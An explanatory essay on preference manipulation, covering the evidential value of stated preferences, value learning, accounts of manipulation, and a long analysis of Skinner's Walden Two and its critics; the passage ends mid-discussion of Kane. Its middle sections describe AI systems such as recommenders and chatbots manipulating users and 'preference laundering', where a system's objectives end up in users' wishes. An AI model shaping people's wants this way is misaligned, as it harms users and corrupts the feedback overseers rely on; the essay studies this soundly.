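# Preference manipulation: when stated preferences stop being evidence of what people want

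## What makes a stated preference evidence

Preference manipulation is influence that changes what people want by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. Critics have long accused advertisers and politicians of it, and researchers now make the same charge about recommendation feeds and chatbots. Much of the debate is about the morality of treating people this way, but manipulation also raises a question about evidence. Economists, elected governments and the builders of machine-learning systems all try to find out what people want so that they can supply it. If the supplier can also create the want, a person's sincere "yes, I want this" may be weak evidence that the thing is good for them.

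The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It belongs to someone, concerns value rather than fact, and ranks one thing against another. Liking tea counts as a preference only if it means liking tea better than something else, such as coffee.

Outsiders cannot observe a preference directly. They rely on stated preferences, meaning what people say they want in words, ratings or survey answers, and revealed preferences, meaning what people's choices suggest they want. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. The idea was very influential, though most economists never fully adopted it. Choices depend on beliefs as well as wants, so a diner who orders soup because she thinks the fish has run out has not revealed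 that she likes soup better. People also have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as the possible results of a lottery draw. To learn about those preferences, one has to ask, and then decide whether to treat the answer as one more piece of behaviour or as a report from the only person with direct access to the preference.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares written instructions with observed choices as evidence of what people prefer. In its experiment, 267 people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. An agent that saw only the 13 choices correctly predicted 74% of people's later choices. An agent that saw only the written instructions predicted 71%, and two observed choices were enough to match that. Most of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of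 putting a preference into words, because instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choice data. Still, about a quarter of participants got better results from their own instructions, and participants asked to pick between the two agents did not choose the better one significantly more often than chance. Both agents were scored against a second round of choices, so the experiment measured how well words and choices predict further choices. It did not test whether either shows what is good for the person choosing.

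### Why anyone relies on preferences

Cost-benefit analysis, a common tool for comparing public policies, measures benefits by what people are willing to pay for them. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, concede that welfare is not the same as satisfying preferences, since people often want things for other people's sake or because they have their facts wrong. But they argue that economists only need preferences to be evidence of welfare. When people care about their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences are a reliable sign of what is good for them. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, concludes that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are poor evidence of benefit.

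Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the three conditions this account depends on. People must have true beliefs about the available options, they must be competent judges of what is good for them, and their choices must aim at their own good. A smoker who knows the risks, judges them correctly and smokes anyway fails the third. Hausman appeals to platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse, to find out when the conditions hold without first settling what well-being is. Hersch objects that the same platitudes also support other measures, such as life-satisfaction surveys and life expectancy, so they give no guidance when the measures disagree. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, makes the related complaint that preferences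 still need to be shown to be reliable. Both criticisms seem right. Hersch's is also useful in practice, because when there is reason to suspect people's preferences, we can still consult their health and life expectancy.

Democracies have a further reason to heed preferences. *Polyarchy* (Dahl, 1971) treats a government's continuing responsiveness to its citizens' preferences as a key characteristic of democracy. On this view, a government might owe people what they want because they want it, whether or not it benefits them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued against basing public action on existing private preferences. According to *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, one of his reasons is that unjust background conditions can produce preferences.

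In value learning, a machine infers what people want from their statements, ratings or behaviour and then acts on the result. It represents the wants as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. Jeon and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating many kinds of human feedback as approximately rational choices, in which the probability of picking an option rises exponentially with its reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the model, in this form:

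P(c | w, β) ∝ exp(β · r_w(ψ(c)))

Here c is the choice and w is a set of weights describing what the person values. The function ψ maps the choice, which may be a correction or a spoken remark, to the course of events it stands for, and r_w is the reward of that course of events. β measures how reliably the person picks what they value. Suppose the first of two options is worth either two points more to the person than the second or two points less. With β at 1, the person picks the first option 88% of the time if it is worth more and 12% of the time if it is worth less. With β at 0, both figures are 50%, so the choice carries no information. The formula has no term for how the person came to have these values.

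Developers train chatbots in a similar way. A reward model learns from people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and the chatbot learns to score well with that model. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that a reward model can pick up features that merely happen to accompany the answers people like.

### What a "yes" is worth

The gap between the 88% and the 12% is what makes the choice informative, and the same goes for spoken answers. A report is evidence of a want only if it is more probable when the want is there than when it is not. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule turns it into a simple multiplication:

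odds after the report = odds before × P(yes | wants it) / P(yes | does not want it)

Suppose a care home asks 200 residents whether they want a weekly concert, and half of them do. Of the 100 who want it, 90 say yes. Of the 100 who don't, 20 say yes anyway, out of politeness or because they misheard. Of the 110 residents who say yes, 90 want the concert, so the probability that a resident who says yes wants it is about 82%. Residents who want the concert are 4.5 times as likely to say yes as those who don't (90/20), which is the likelihood ratio.

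Now suppose the director, who is known to love concerts, collects the answers in person. Of those who want the concert, 95 say yes, and so do 80 of those who do not. The home now has 175 yeses instead of 110, but each is much weaker evidence. The probability that a resident who says yes wants the concert is 95/175, or about 54%, hardly better than the even odds at the start. The pressure weakens a "no" less. A "no" used to lower the probability that the resident wants the concert to 11%, and now lowers it to 20%. Anyone who did not know about the director's visit and kept using the old rates would put the probability after a yes at 82% and be badly overconfident.

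The first way a stated preference can fail is that what a person wants stays the same, but their report no longer matches it. Familiar remedies include anonymous ballots, neutral wording and comparing what people say with what they choose.

The second failure is harder to spot because the report is accurate. The person wants what they say they want, but the arrangement being judged produced the want. This is an induced preference, one that a person has because someone or something else brought it about. Suppose the question is now whether the care home as a whole serves its residents well, with even odds at the start. If 90% of residents are satisfied in good homes and 30% in bad ones, a satisfied resident raises the probability that the home is good to 75%. But suppose that both kinds of home train their residents to be content, and 90% are satisfied in either. The likelihood ratio is then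 1, so a satisfied resident leaves the probability at 50%, or wherever it started. More interviews would not help, because each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and neither would a lie detector, because the residents are telling the truth.

Less thorough training also weakens the evidence. If it raises satisfaction in the bad homes only to 60%, a resident's satisfaction still raises the probability that the home is good, but to 60% instead of 75%.

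All preferences have causes, and having a cause doesn't make a preference worthless as evidence. Someone who loves chamber music after years of lessons has an induced preference too. But if the lessons would not have made her enjoy music that had nothing to offer her, her enjoyment is still a sign that chamber music does. A preference loses its value as evidence when the process behind it would have produced the same satisfaction whatever its object was like. In Hausman's terms, thorough training breaks the second condition, because the residents are no longer competent judges if their verdict would be the same whatever the home was like. Whether a trained want is still the person's own is a separate question, and theories of autonomy answer it differently.

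The second failure does most harm to those who treat preferences as evidence. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* takes the rival view, that welfare consists in satisfying a person's informed preferences. On that view, satisfying an induced want might itself be a benefit, depending on whether the want counts as informed. Informed preferences are commonly defined as those the person would have after calm and thorough deliberation with all the relevant facts, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences remarks that there seems to be no easy way of finding out what those would be. The democratic reason runs into similar trouble, since a government that shapes its citizens' wishes and then carries them out may be responding only to itself.

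For machines the loop can close without anyone planning it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of work suggesting that people partly construct their preferences in interaction, even while answering the question. People look more kindly on a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the two figures amount to the same thing. A system that learns from its users' signals while shaping what they attend to and come to want is therefore helping to produce its own target. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for the case in which the system's own objectives end up in its users' wishes. (Confusingly, welfare theorists use "laundering" for nearly the opposite, the filtering of bad preferences out of the count.)

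### Ways of changing what people want

A company that wants its staff to cycle to work could publish figures on cost and fitness that anyone can check. This is rational persuasion, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes as giving people facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence and leaving them room to reflect. The company could instead serve free coffee at the bicycle rack every morning until the ride itself begins to feel pleasant. This is conditioning, which changes how likely a behaviour is by controlling what follows it or what it is paired with. The company could also close the car park, which changes the options. Or it could play on an anxious employee's fear that colleagues despise people who drive, which most people would call manipulation.

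These methods differ in what the cyclists' behaviour shows afterwards. Persuasion would have failed if the figures had been bad, so a preference that came from the figures is still some evidence of the merits of cycling. The coffee works equally well whether or not cycling suits the person. Closing the car park changes what people do but may not change what they want, in which case the full bicycle rack is a poor guide to what they would rather do. The philosopher Joseph Raz used this difference to separate coercion, which interferes with a person's options, from manipulation, which "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Philosophers disagree on whether nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any, are manipulation. One disputed case is a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate because patients agree to the operation more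 readily that way.

They disagree about the definition as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main definitions, each of which has trouble with some ordinary example. If manipulation means bypassing reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine, then a guilt trip does not count, since its victim is thinking hard. Behavioural conditioning would count, although the entry adds that its power is almost certainly exaggerated in the popular imagination. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. That includes gaslighting but excludes nagging, which is obvious to its target. Others define it as trickery, in which the manipulator induces a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention, as Iago does to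 Othello. This definition also excludes nagging, as well as charm. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King count pressure that stops short of coercion, such as a doctor making it plain that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, but defining manipulation as pressure excludes tricks that involve none.

Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure doesn't explain what the two have in common. Robert Noggle recently proposed that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure makes someone give in against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work and treats manipulation as a cluster of features with no sharp boundary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

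The most useful accounts of manipulation for the question of evidence are Moti Gorin's and Massimo Renzo's. Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and Renzo describes it as influence that interferes with the target's efforts to respond to them. Influence that does not track reasons would have worked just as well had the reasons pointed the other way, so the stated preference is equally likely in either case and the likelihood ratio is 1. A manipulator who steers people only towards what is good for them is an exception, but then the preference is evidence of the manipulator's judgement. The encyclopedia's objection is that these accounts do not settle which kinds of reasons matter, whether moral or prudential, objective or subjective. Prudential reasons are the obvious choice when the issue is whether an arrangement serves a person.

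Most of these accounts were written with human manipulators in mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses four axes intended to also fit software whose designers never meant it to manipulate anyone: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if changing them raises the reward it receives in training. It won't necessarily act on that incentive, and it could in principle manipulate people by accident without one. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, which makes no claim about machine minds. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition that left it out would count a single accident as manipulation. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.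 But nearly all users are ignorant of something about the software they use, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance should count.

Harm is the most contentious of the four because it needs a comparison. The person as they were at the start is a poor baseline, since people change anyway and often for the better. A no-influence baseline, meaning how the person's preferences would have developed without the system, seems better but is hard to specify. The alternative to a recommendation feed could be a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and people might have grown more polarised without the original feed. Dropping harm and condemning all intentional influence would avoid the comparison, but it would also condemn software that chooses the order of a pupil's mathematics exercises, which is useless unless it changes what the pupil believes. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish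 two kinds of harm. They argue that manipulation always involves process harm, because it subverts the person's reasoning, and may also lead to outcome harm, depending on whether it succeeds and whether the change is bad for the person.

### Four tests

Since no definition is generally accepted, it helps to have questions to ask about a particular preference. The four below draw on ideas from the literature, and their names are only shorthand.

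A preference passes the reasons test, which follows Gorin and Renzo, if it changed through considerations the person could assess. This is true of the cyclists who read the figures but not of those who came for the coffee.

A preference passes the disclosure test if the person would keep it after learning how it came about. The philosopher Elijah Millgram imagines a car salesman who, to do his job well, makes himself like the useless extras his firm sells. After he is laid off, the dealer offers him a car with all of them. He remembers how he came to like them and does not act on that preference. The test depends on that memory, but people have usually forgotten how they came by their tastes or never knew.

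The removal test is to stop the influence, or offer new options, and see whether the preference lasts. It is a practical counterpart to the no-influence baseline that uses an observation instead of a guess about what would have happened. Failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it, since a preference may last only because the training was thorough.

The earlier-self test is whether the person would have accepted the change before it happened. Carroll and colleagues suggest that online platforms apply a version of it by asking users how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, having the recommender take the answer into account, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change. Such answers express meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, including how they may change. Platforms have an interest in ignoring some of them. The earlier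 self is also not always the better judge, since few six-year-olds would choose to learn long division. And people whose surroundings have shaped them since infancy, like the children in *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community, have no earlier self to ask.

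## Walden Two: a community that trains people to want what it provides

In *Walden Two* (1948), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner imagined a rural community of nearly a thousand people whose founder, T. E. Frazier, uses the science of behaviour to make them content. Most of the novel is conversation. The narrator, a psychology professor named Burris, visits for a few days with a small party about ten years after the community was founded. Frazier shows them round and argues with one of the visitors, a philosopher named Castle, who comes to suspect that the place is a fraud or a secret dictatorship. Two of the younger visitors decide to join. Burris leaves, but changes his mind on the way home, gives up his university post and returns on foot.

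Nobody in Walden Two earns money, and goods and services are free. According to the study guide SparkNotes, each member owes about four labour credits a day. Unpleasant work such as cleaning sewers earns more credits per hour than easy work, so a day's share takes two to six hours. Everyone follows the Walden Code, rules of conduct that, among other things, discourage members from thanking one another.

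Six Planners make policy, and Managers run the separate branches of work. *Scientocracy* (Nicolaus, 1980), a defence of this system, collects the passages on how they are chosen. Planners serve for at most ten years, and the board picks each replacement from two candidates nominated by the Managers. Ordinary members do not elect the Managers either, because Frazier thinks laypeople cannot judge experts. When Castle objects that this leaves the members with no voice, Frazier replies that they do not want one.

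### Reinforcement instead of punishment

The community's main method is operant conditioning, which changes behaviour through its consequences. A hungry rat that gets food when it presses a lever will press it more often, so the food is a reinforcer. Skinner's textbook *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; B. F. Skinner Foundation edition, 2014) defines a reinforcer purely by its effect, as anything that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. A positive reinforcer has this effect when it is presented, as food does, and a negative reinforcer when it is removed, as when someone switches off a loud noise. Punishment means presenting something unpleasant or taking away something good.

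Skinner thought punishment works badly. If a mother pinches her child for giggling, the child keeps the tendency to giggle, but the first signs of a giggle now make her anxious, so she does something else to relieve the anxiety. Once the pinching has stopped for long enough, the giggling comes back. In the meantime, the child may have become fearful, angry or awkward. Rewarding some other behaviour seemed to Skinner to have fewer of these side effects.

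Late in the novel, Skinner has Frazier conclude that people under this kind of control feel free because they are doing what they want to do, and so have no reason to revolt. Frazier says the planners control "not the final behavior, but the inclination to behave", meaning people's motives, desires and wishes. He openly claims to induce preferences and regards this as an achievement.

Reinforcement works on people, at least for some kinds of behaviour. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969; B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), Skinner describes an experiment by Ayllon and Haughton on a hospital ward, where several attendants needed half an hour to get thirty women with schizophrenia to the dining room. Skinner believed that the attention was rewarding the women for holding back. The experimenters told the attendants to stop helping. Anyone who arrived within half an hour of a bell could eat,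 and the others went without. Only a few women came to the first meal, but eventually all of them came, and the experimenters then cut the time limit in stages to five minutes. A failure would have been obvious, because the women would have stayed away. But the experiment measured only whether they walked to dinner, which doesn't show whether they liked the new arrangement or were better off under it.

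Skinner also describes a project at the National Training School for Boys in Washington that came closer to redesigning a whole way of life. The juvenile delinquents there could do nothing all day and still get plain food and a place to sleep. They could also earn points, mostly by studying, and spend them on better food, a private room or a trip out. Skinner reports that morale improved and that many boys who had failed at school found they could learn quickly. The learning is better evidence of benefit than the morale, because a boy can keep what he learned after he leaves and anyone can test it.

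### Training children before the age of six

Frazier and a colleague, Simmons, read moral works from Plato to Freud, collected the techniques of self-control they found, and worked out how to teach them to small children. All ethical training ends by the age of six, and Frazier starts it early because the community still controls a young child's social surroundings.

At three or four, each child receives a lollipop dipped in powdered sugar, so that a single lick will show. The child may eat it later in the day if it is still unlicked. The teachers first ask the children to watch their own behaviour while they look at the lollipops. They then hide the lollipops and ask the children to notice whether they feel happier or less tense. After an interesting game, the teachers remind the children of the lollipops and ask how they feel about them. When the teachers repeat the exercise a day or so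 later, the children all run to put the lollipops in their lockers. In a harder version, the children wear the lollipops round their necks for a few hours and must learn to ignore them.

Other exercises build up tolerance in small doses, which Frazier compares to immunisation. Children drink cocoa with less and less sugar until they can take it without making a face, and they put up with gradually stronger electric shocks. After a long walk, a hungry group comes home expecting supper and has to stand for five minutes in front of steaming bowls of soup. At first the children may joke or sing to pass the time, but later the teachers forbid this and each child has to cope in silence. Later still, the children count off into heads and tails, and a coin toss decides which group sits down to eat while the other stands for another five minutes. Frazier says that the losers seldom resent the winners,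 and that any resentment they do feel is against luck itself, where it does little harm.

Castle calls this sadism. Frazier answers that nobody uses the discomforts as punishment and that they are trivial for a child who has had the earlier lessons. He says ordinary childhoods contain worse discomforts, which nobody controls, and which leave a few children brave but others cruel or frightened. He has a point. A child who hides the lollipop has learned something true about temptation, and the exercise lets her check it against her own feelings. She can also use the skill whatever she later wants, so this part of the training does fairly well on the reasons test.

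The soup lesson is worse evidence of how the children feel, because of how Frazier marks it. He says the children treat the wait like a problem in arithmetic, and that groaning or complaining is a wrong answer. A child who hates the wait and has learned to hide it therefore gets the same mark as a child who doesn't mind. Burris suggests that the silent stage might produce quietly resentful children. Frazier agrees that the stage is dangerous, and says the staff follow each child carefully and go back a little if the child hasn't picked up the techniques. He doesn't say how they would recognise resentment in children who have learned not to complain.

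### Mrs Nash and the word jealousy

Frazier offers Mrs Nash, who looks after the youngest children, as proof that the training works. While the visitors are in the nursery, five or six children get ready for a picnic, and Castle asks whether the ones who stay behind are ever jealous. Mrs Nash doesn't understand him, even after he explains that he means jealousy or envy. Frazier tells her he hopes she won't try to understand. Outside, he says that her puzzlement is "proof enough" that the children are seldom envious or jealous.

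Mrs Nash's puzzled look when Castle asks about jealousy is poor proof that she doesn't know the feeling. She was twelve when Walden Two began, twice the age at which ethical training now ends, and Frazier himself says she could probably remember being jealous. If she can, she should at least recognise the word. She is also puzzled a moment later when Burris tries to thank her, probably because the Code discourages thanks. A puzzled look in Walden Two may therefore come from a rule about what people say to each other, and may show little about what they feel.

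Castle had asked about the children who were not going on the picnic. Other children had been playing on the porch and in the yard a few minutes earlier. The visitors could have gone back to see how they felt about missing the picnic, but nobody did.

As a scientist, Skinner would have wanted better evidence. In his 1953 textbook, he warns that people's answers about what reinforces them are not necessarily reliable, because they often cannot see the connection. He prefers to alternately supply and withhold the suspected reinforcer and watch whether the behaviour comes and goes, which is close to the removal test.

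But trained behaviour can long outlast its rewards. It lasts longest when the rewards came only now and then, and under some reward schedules a pigeon may respond as many as 10,000 times after the food stops. Skinner also reports that pigeons still responded at length when tested six years after their last reward. If people's wants are anything like this, a former member's longing for Walden Two would be weak evidence that life there was good.

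### What an observer could learn from contentment

The adults Burris meets seem peaceful, busy and happy. But if they would have been equally content in a worse place, their contentment is no evidence that Walden Two is a good one. The same is true of the trained residents of the care home.

Complaints can be stronger evidence than praise if the training is strong but imperfect. In the care-home example with less thorough training, a satisfied resident raised the probability that the home was good only from 50% to 60%, but a dissatisfied one would lower it to 20%. An investigator in Walden Two should therefore spend less time with the happy majority and look for members who are unhappy despite the training. Such members could make themselves heard through elections, but Walden Two holds none, and its members have supposedly stopped wanting them.

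The dates in the novel make the adults' contentment even harder to interpret. The community is ten years old, so a child who was three at the start is now thirteen, and none of the adults can have gone through the lollipop and soup lessons there as small children. Many presumably joined because they liked the idea of the place, so their contentment may have more to do with who chose to come than with anything the planners did. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Skinner, B F* remarks that the community seems older than the ten years Skinner gives it. It would have to be older for the adults to be evidence of what Frazier's nursery does.

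Walden Two easily passes the disclosure test. Frazier describes the training freely to strangers, and Burris supposes that members become more loyal when they learn about the fears and jealousies of the outside world. But someone trained from the age of three to like the community would probably learn to approve of the training too, so their approval would be no better evidence of what they want than their liking for the community.

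The earlier-self test gives different results for adults and children. Burris accepts the life before it has had much chance to change him, whereas the children never had the choice. Skinner gives little weight to what people think beforehand. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, he writes that the aim is a way of life that pleases the people who live it. Outsiders' tastes may affect whether they join, but he thinks those tastes have no bearing on how good the design is, because outsiders are also products of a culture. He compares the critic who judges Walden Two by his own tastes to a child who is glad not to like broccoli, because if he liked it he would eat a lot of it, and he hates it.

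Nicolaus goes further, arguing that people who grew up without alcohol or caffeine would not want them, and that adults who protest at losing such things only show how strongly they were conditioned earlier. He concludes that behavioural technology will have to "reconstruct personal histories" until people find the better design acceptable.

Skinner is right that the critic's dislike has causes too. But if upbringing explains the critic's dislike and the member's enjoyment equally well, neither is much use as evidence, and it is inconsistent to discard the dislike and keep the enjoyment. The community then has to be judged by something that upbringing distorts less easily. Skinner has another standard, which is whether a culture survives, copes with emergencies and gets better at doing both. That is harder to produce by training people to be pleased, but it is a poor guide to what is good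 for the members because, as Skinner points out, a culture can survive by inducing heroes and martyrs to die for it. Health and working hours would be better guides. Walden Two does very well on both, but it is a fictional community and Skinner chose those results.

### Faith and experiment

Skinner put some of these doubts into the book himself. While Frazier is explaining the coin toss, Burris notices that he is nervous and becomes fairly sure that he has not tested most of these practices, since ten years would hardly have been long enough. Burris decides that Frazier is "working on faith" and is bothered by it. Time's *Skinner's Utopia* (1971) calls Frazier Skinner's alter ego, while the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes Burris as the author's stand-in (the B in B. F. Skinner stands for Burrhus), so both sides of the argument may be Skinner's own.

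Frazier insists that he experiments, and says his staff try many techniques, work out the schedules by trial and watch for unwanted effects. Yet in his account of the training he mentions no group of children who went without it. The children might have been just as calm without the soup lesson, because they live in a place with plenty to eat and little to fear. He also doesn't say what result would make him drop a lesson. When Castle complains that a life without rivalry is like a watch without its mainspring, Frazier calls this an experimental question and tells him he has the wrong answer, but cites no experiment.

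A fair trial would not have been hard to design. Half the children could have skipped the soup lesson. Some years later, observers who did not know which half could have watched both groups in situations they had not rehearsed.

Skinner's defenders can reply that this is the sort of trial he wanted. The behaviour analysts Deborah Altus and Edward Morris argue that his utopian vision consisted in only one of Walden Two's practices, the use of empirical methods to find out what works. The novel gives them some support, since Frazier says that he has badly misrepresented the system if his visitors think any of its practices are fixed. *Potential Contributions of Behavior Analysis to Research on Pro-environmental Behavior* (2022) similarly describes a community that chooses its practices on evidence rather than dogma. If this reading is right, an objection to the soup lesson is not an objection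 to Skinner, because a better-run Walden Two would have tested the lesson and might have dropped it.

Altus and Morris also point to the later record of applied behaviour analysis, the practical field that grew out of Skinner's work. The research they cite includes attempts to get nurses to wear gloves and drivers to fasten their seat belts. Anyone can tell whether such an experiment has failed by counting the gloves and seat belts. It is much harder to experiment on a whole way of life, because the experimenter needs a measure of success that the way of life doesn't distort. If the measure is how satisfied people are, the practice that scores highest may be the one that best trains people to be satisfied. A commitment to experiment is a good answer to the charge of dogmatism, but it doesn't solve the problem of what to measure.

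### Twin Oaks and Los Horcones

Several groups tried to build a real Walden Two. Twin Oaks began in Louisa County, Virginia, in 1967 and has grown to about a hundred people, a tenth the size of Skinner's fictional community. It no longer considers itself a Walden Two community, but it still uses labour credits and a modified version of the Planners and Managers system.

Los Horcones, a much smaller community at Hermosillo in Mexico, did roughly the opposite. It has no Planners or Managers but has kept its commitment to the science of behaviour. It developed its own system of government, which it calls "personocracy", through continual experiment. *Walden Two and Social Change* (Comunidad Los Horcones, 1989) dates the community's founding to 1973 and presents its success since then as a sign of what behavioural principles can do for society. Skinner said in 1989 that Los Horcones came closest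 to the engineered utopia he had described.

Most of the other communities did not last. Hilke Kuhlmann, who wrote a history of them, observes that many of their founders identified with Frazier or wanted to be like him, which suggests that the novel appealed especially to people who hoped to design a community themselves.

The adults who settled at Twin Oaks and Los Horcones had lived elsewhere and could compare. Their decision to stay is some evidence that the life suited them, but the people it didn't suit will mostly have left, so a survey of members would miss them. Children who grew up in such a community would be closer to the case Frazier describes.

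## Whether conditioned wants are a person's own

Suppose that Ruth was born in Walden Two, is now twenty-five, and wants to stay. If her training was thorough, her wish is poor evidence that the place is good for her. But adults are normally entitled to run their own lives even when they run them badly, so outsiders may have to respect the wish anyway if it is really hers. They have much less reason to if it is the planners' wish and Ruth merely carries it out. Skinner thought it was a mistake to divide wants this way.

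### Skinner's argument that something always controls us

In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), Skinner argues that people's genes and surroundings control everything they do. A parent who decides not to control a child doesn't set the child free, because other parts of the child's surroundings then control what the child does. In his view, we can only choose between kinds of control, and we should aim "to free men, not from control, but from certain kinds of control".

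People overlook this, he thinks, because they notice control mainly when it hurts. A slave under the whip runs away or fights back, and books about liberty encourage others to do the same. Control by reward provokes less resistance. A government that runs a lottery may raise as much money as it would through a tax, but the only people who object are those who disapprove of gambling and seldom play. Prisoners who volunteer to test new drugs in return for a shorter sentence seem to choose freely, yet the state imposed the sentence it is offering to shorten. When the government paid farmers in the 1930s to grow less, the US Supreme Court ruled that the power to give or withhold unlimited benefits is a power to coerce, but it later decided that treating temptation as coercion would cause the law endless difficulties.

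Skinner concludes that feeling free is an unreliable guide. He writes that the real threat is a system of slavery so well designed that it does not breed revolt. Frazier had said that the members of Walden Two feel free and have no reason to revolt, but by the standard of Skinner's later book, that proves very little. Skinner would instead judge a form of control by all its consequences, including delayed ones.

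### Krutch, Rogers and Chomsky

The critic Joseph Wood Krutch attacked B. F. Skinner's *Walden Two* in *The Measure of Man* (1954). He feared that a successful science of behaviour would bring an unprecedented tyranny over people's minds, and that nothing unplanned could ever emerge again in a planned culture. Skinner replied in "Freedom and the Control of Men" that accidents have no special virtue and that experimenters can produce more variety than chance does. The essay, included in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, also attributes people's admiration for heroism and unrewarding labour to their own cultural conditioning.

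The reply about variety is only half convincing. Planners can try out more versions of the soup lesson than chance would produce. But if they also train everyone who will judge the results, nobody is left who could notice that all the versions are bad. Even if most of Krutch's unplanned outbreaks are no improvement, they are valuable as a check on the planners.

The psychotherapist Carl Rogers debated Skinner in Chicago in September 1956, and the journal *Science* published the exchange that year as *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior*. Rogers agreed that psychologists could control people but objected, as Dooley recounts in *Kuhn and Psychology*, that science cannot choose the purpose of the control. Engineers can work out the best way to build a bridge once someone has decided to have one, but they cannot use engineering to test whether that decision was right. Similarly,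 a science of behaviour can compare methods of control but cannot show that controlling people is a good policy.

Rogers also drew on his experience as a therapist, reporting that clients became submissive and rigid when the therapist controlled them, and open and creative when the therapist refused to. Skinner answered that a therapist who gives up control only leaves the client under the control of other parts of their world. He asked what evidence there was that the client ever made a truly inner choice. Dooley sees the debate as a clash between two conceptions of psychology with different standards of evidence, so neither man could persuade the other. This seems right about inner choice, since Skinner would have looked for a hidden reinforcer behind any example Rogers offered.

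Skinner later suggested that instead of asking who will exert the control, people should ask which conditions make controllers act like tyrants and which make them act like "men and women of good will" (*Cumulative Record*, chapter 32, quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation). Those conditions are useful to study, but researchers would first have to decide who counts as a tyrant, so the question about purposes remains.

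Another Rogers paper, *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, contains better evidence against Skinner. It describes an experiment by the psychologist Richard Crutchfield in which a majority gave clearly false answers. About a third of the participants' responses followed the majority closely, but some individuals hardly gave way. These independent participants were confident and undefensive, and Rogers thought they strongly resembled people who grew up in democratic homes or had accepting teachers. He concluded that psychologists were learning how to produce either passive followers or independent citizens. Skinner could rightly say that both kinds of upbringing are control, but the conformists' answers mainly show what the majority said, while the independent participants' answers show what was in front of them. For anyone who relies on people's reports,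 this difference matters more than whether the control was pleasant.

The linguist Noam Chomsky doubted that Skinner had the powers he claimed. *The Case Against B.F. Skinner* (Chomsky, 1971) accepts that threats and rewards can control behaviour, but finds no scientific support for Skinner's other claims. Skinner translates "You should read *David Copperfield*" as "You will be reinforced if you read *David Copperfield*". Chomsky says this translation makes no sense if "reinforced" has its laboratory meaning, that some behaviour becomes more frequent. If it just means that the reader will enjoy the book, Skinner has replaced an ordinary word with a technical one without explaining anything.

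Chomsky makes a similar objection to Skinner's definition of wanting. Skinner counts people as wanting something if they go after it when they get the chance. If he means "if and only if", as Chomsky thinks he does, then nobody can want a thing and hold back out of conscience. The definition also leaves little room to ask whether a want is a person's own, because it reduces wants to patterns of behaviour.

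Chomsky's most useful point is about persuasion, which Skinner treats as a weak form of control that works by pointing to attractive consequences. If that were all, an argument would persuade people just as well with its steps shuffled. A doctor's case against smoking can change what a smoker does, but its effect on a rational smoker depends on whether the conclusion follows. The reasons test checks for this dependence on good reasons.

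Elsewhere Chomsky is less fair to Skinner. He describes a concentration camp where the threat of death is so complete that nobody ever has to be punished, and says that Skinner's scheme contains no objection to it. But Skinner counts threats as aversive control, which he wanted to reduce. The happy slave, an example Skinner raised himself, is a harder case for him. He answered his critics at length in *About Behaviorism* (1974), which a reviewer in *Partisan Review* (1974) expected to give them more to use against him.

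If Chomsky is right that the conditioning technology is weak, Ruth's contentment is better evidence of what she wants, because planners who cannot make people happy with just anything have to offer them something they like.

### Kane and Fischer on controlling what you want

The philosopher Robert Kane (2019) grants that Ruth can do what she wants. In *Dimensions of Responsibility*, he calls this freedom of action, the power to express the will one already has, and distinguishes it from freedom of the will, the power to form that will. He thinks Walden Two offers only freedom of action. Frazier calls it the freest place on earth, but its members can have everything they want because the planners made sure that they want only what is available.

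Kane thinks that freedom of the will requires ultimate responsibility. Roughly, to be ultimately responsible for something, a person must also be responsible for anything that was sufficient to bring it about. If Ruth's training was sufficient to make her want to stay, she is not ultimately responsible for that want, because she was not responsible for the training.

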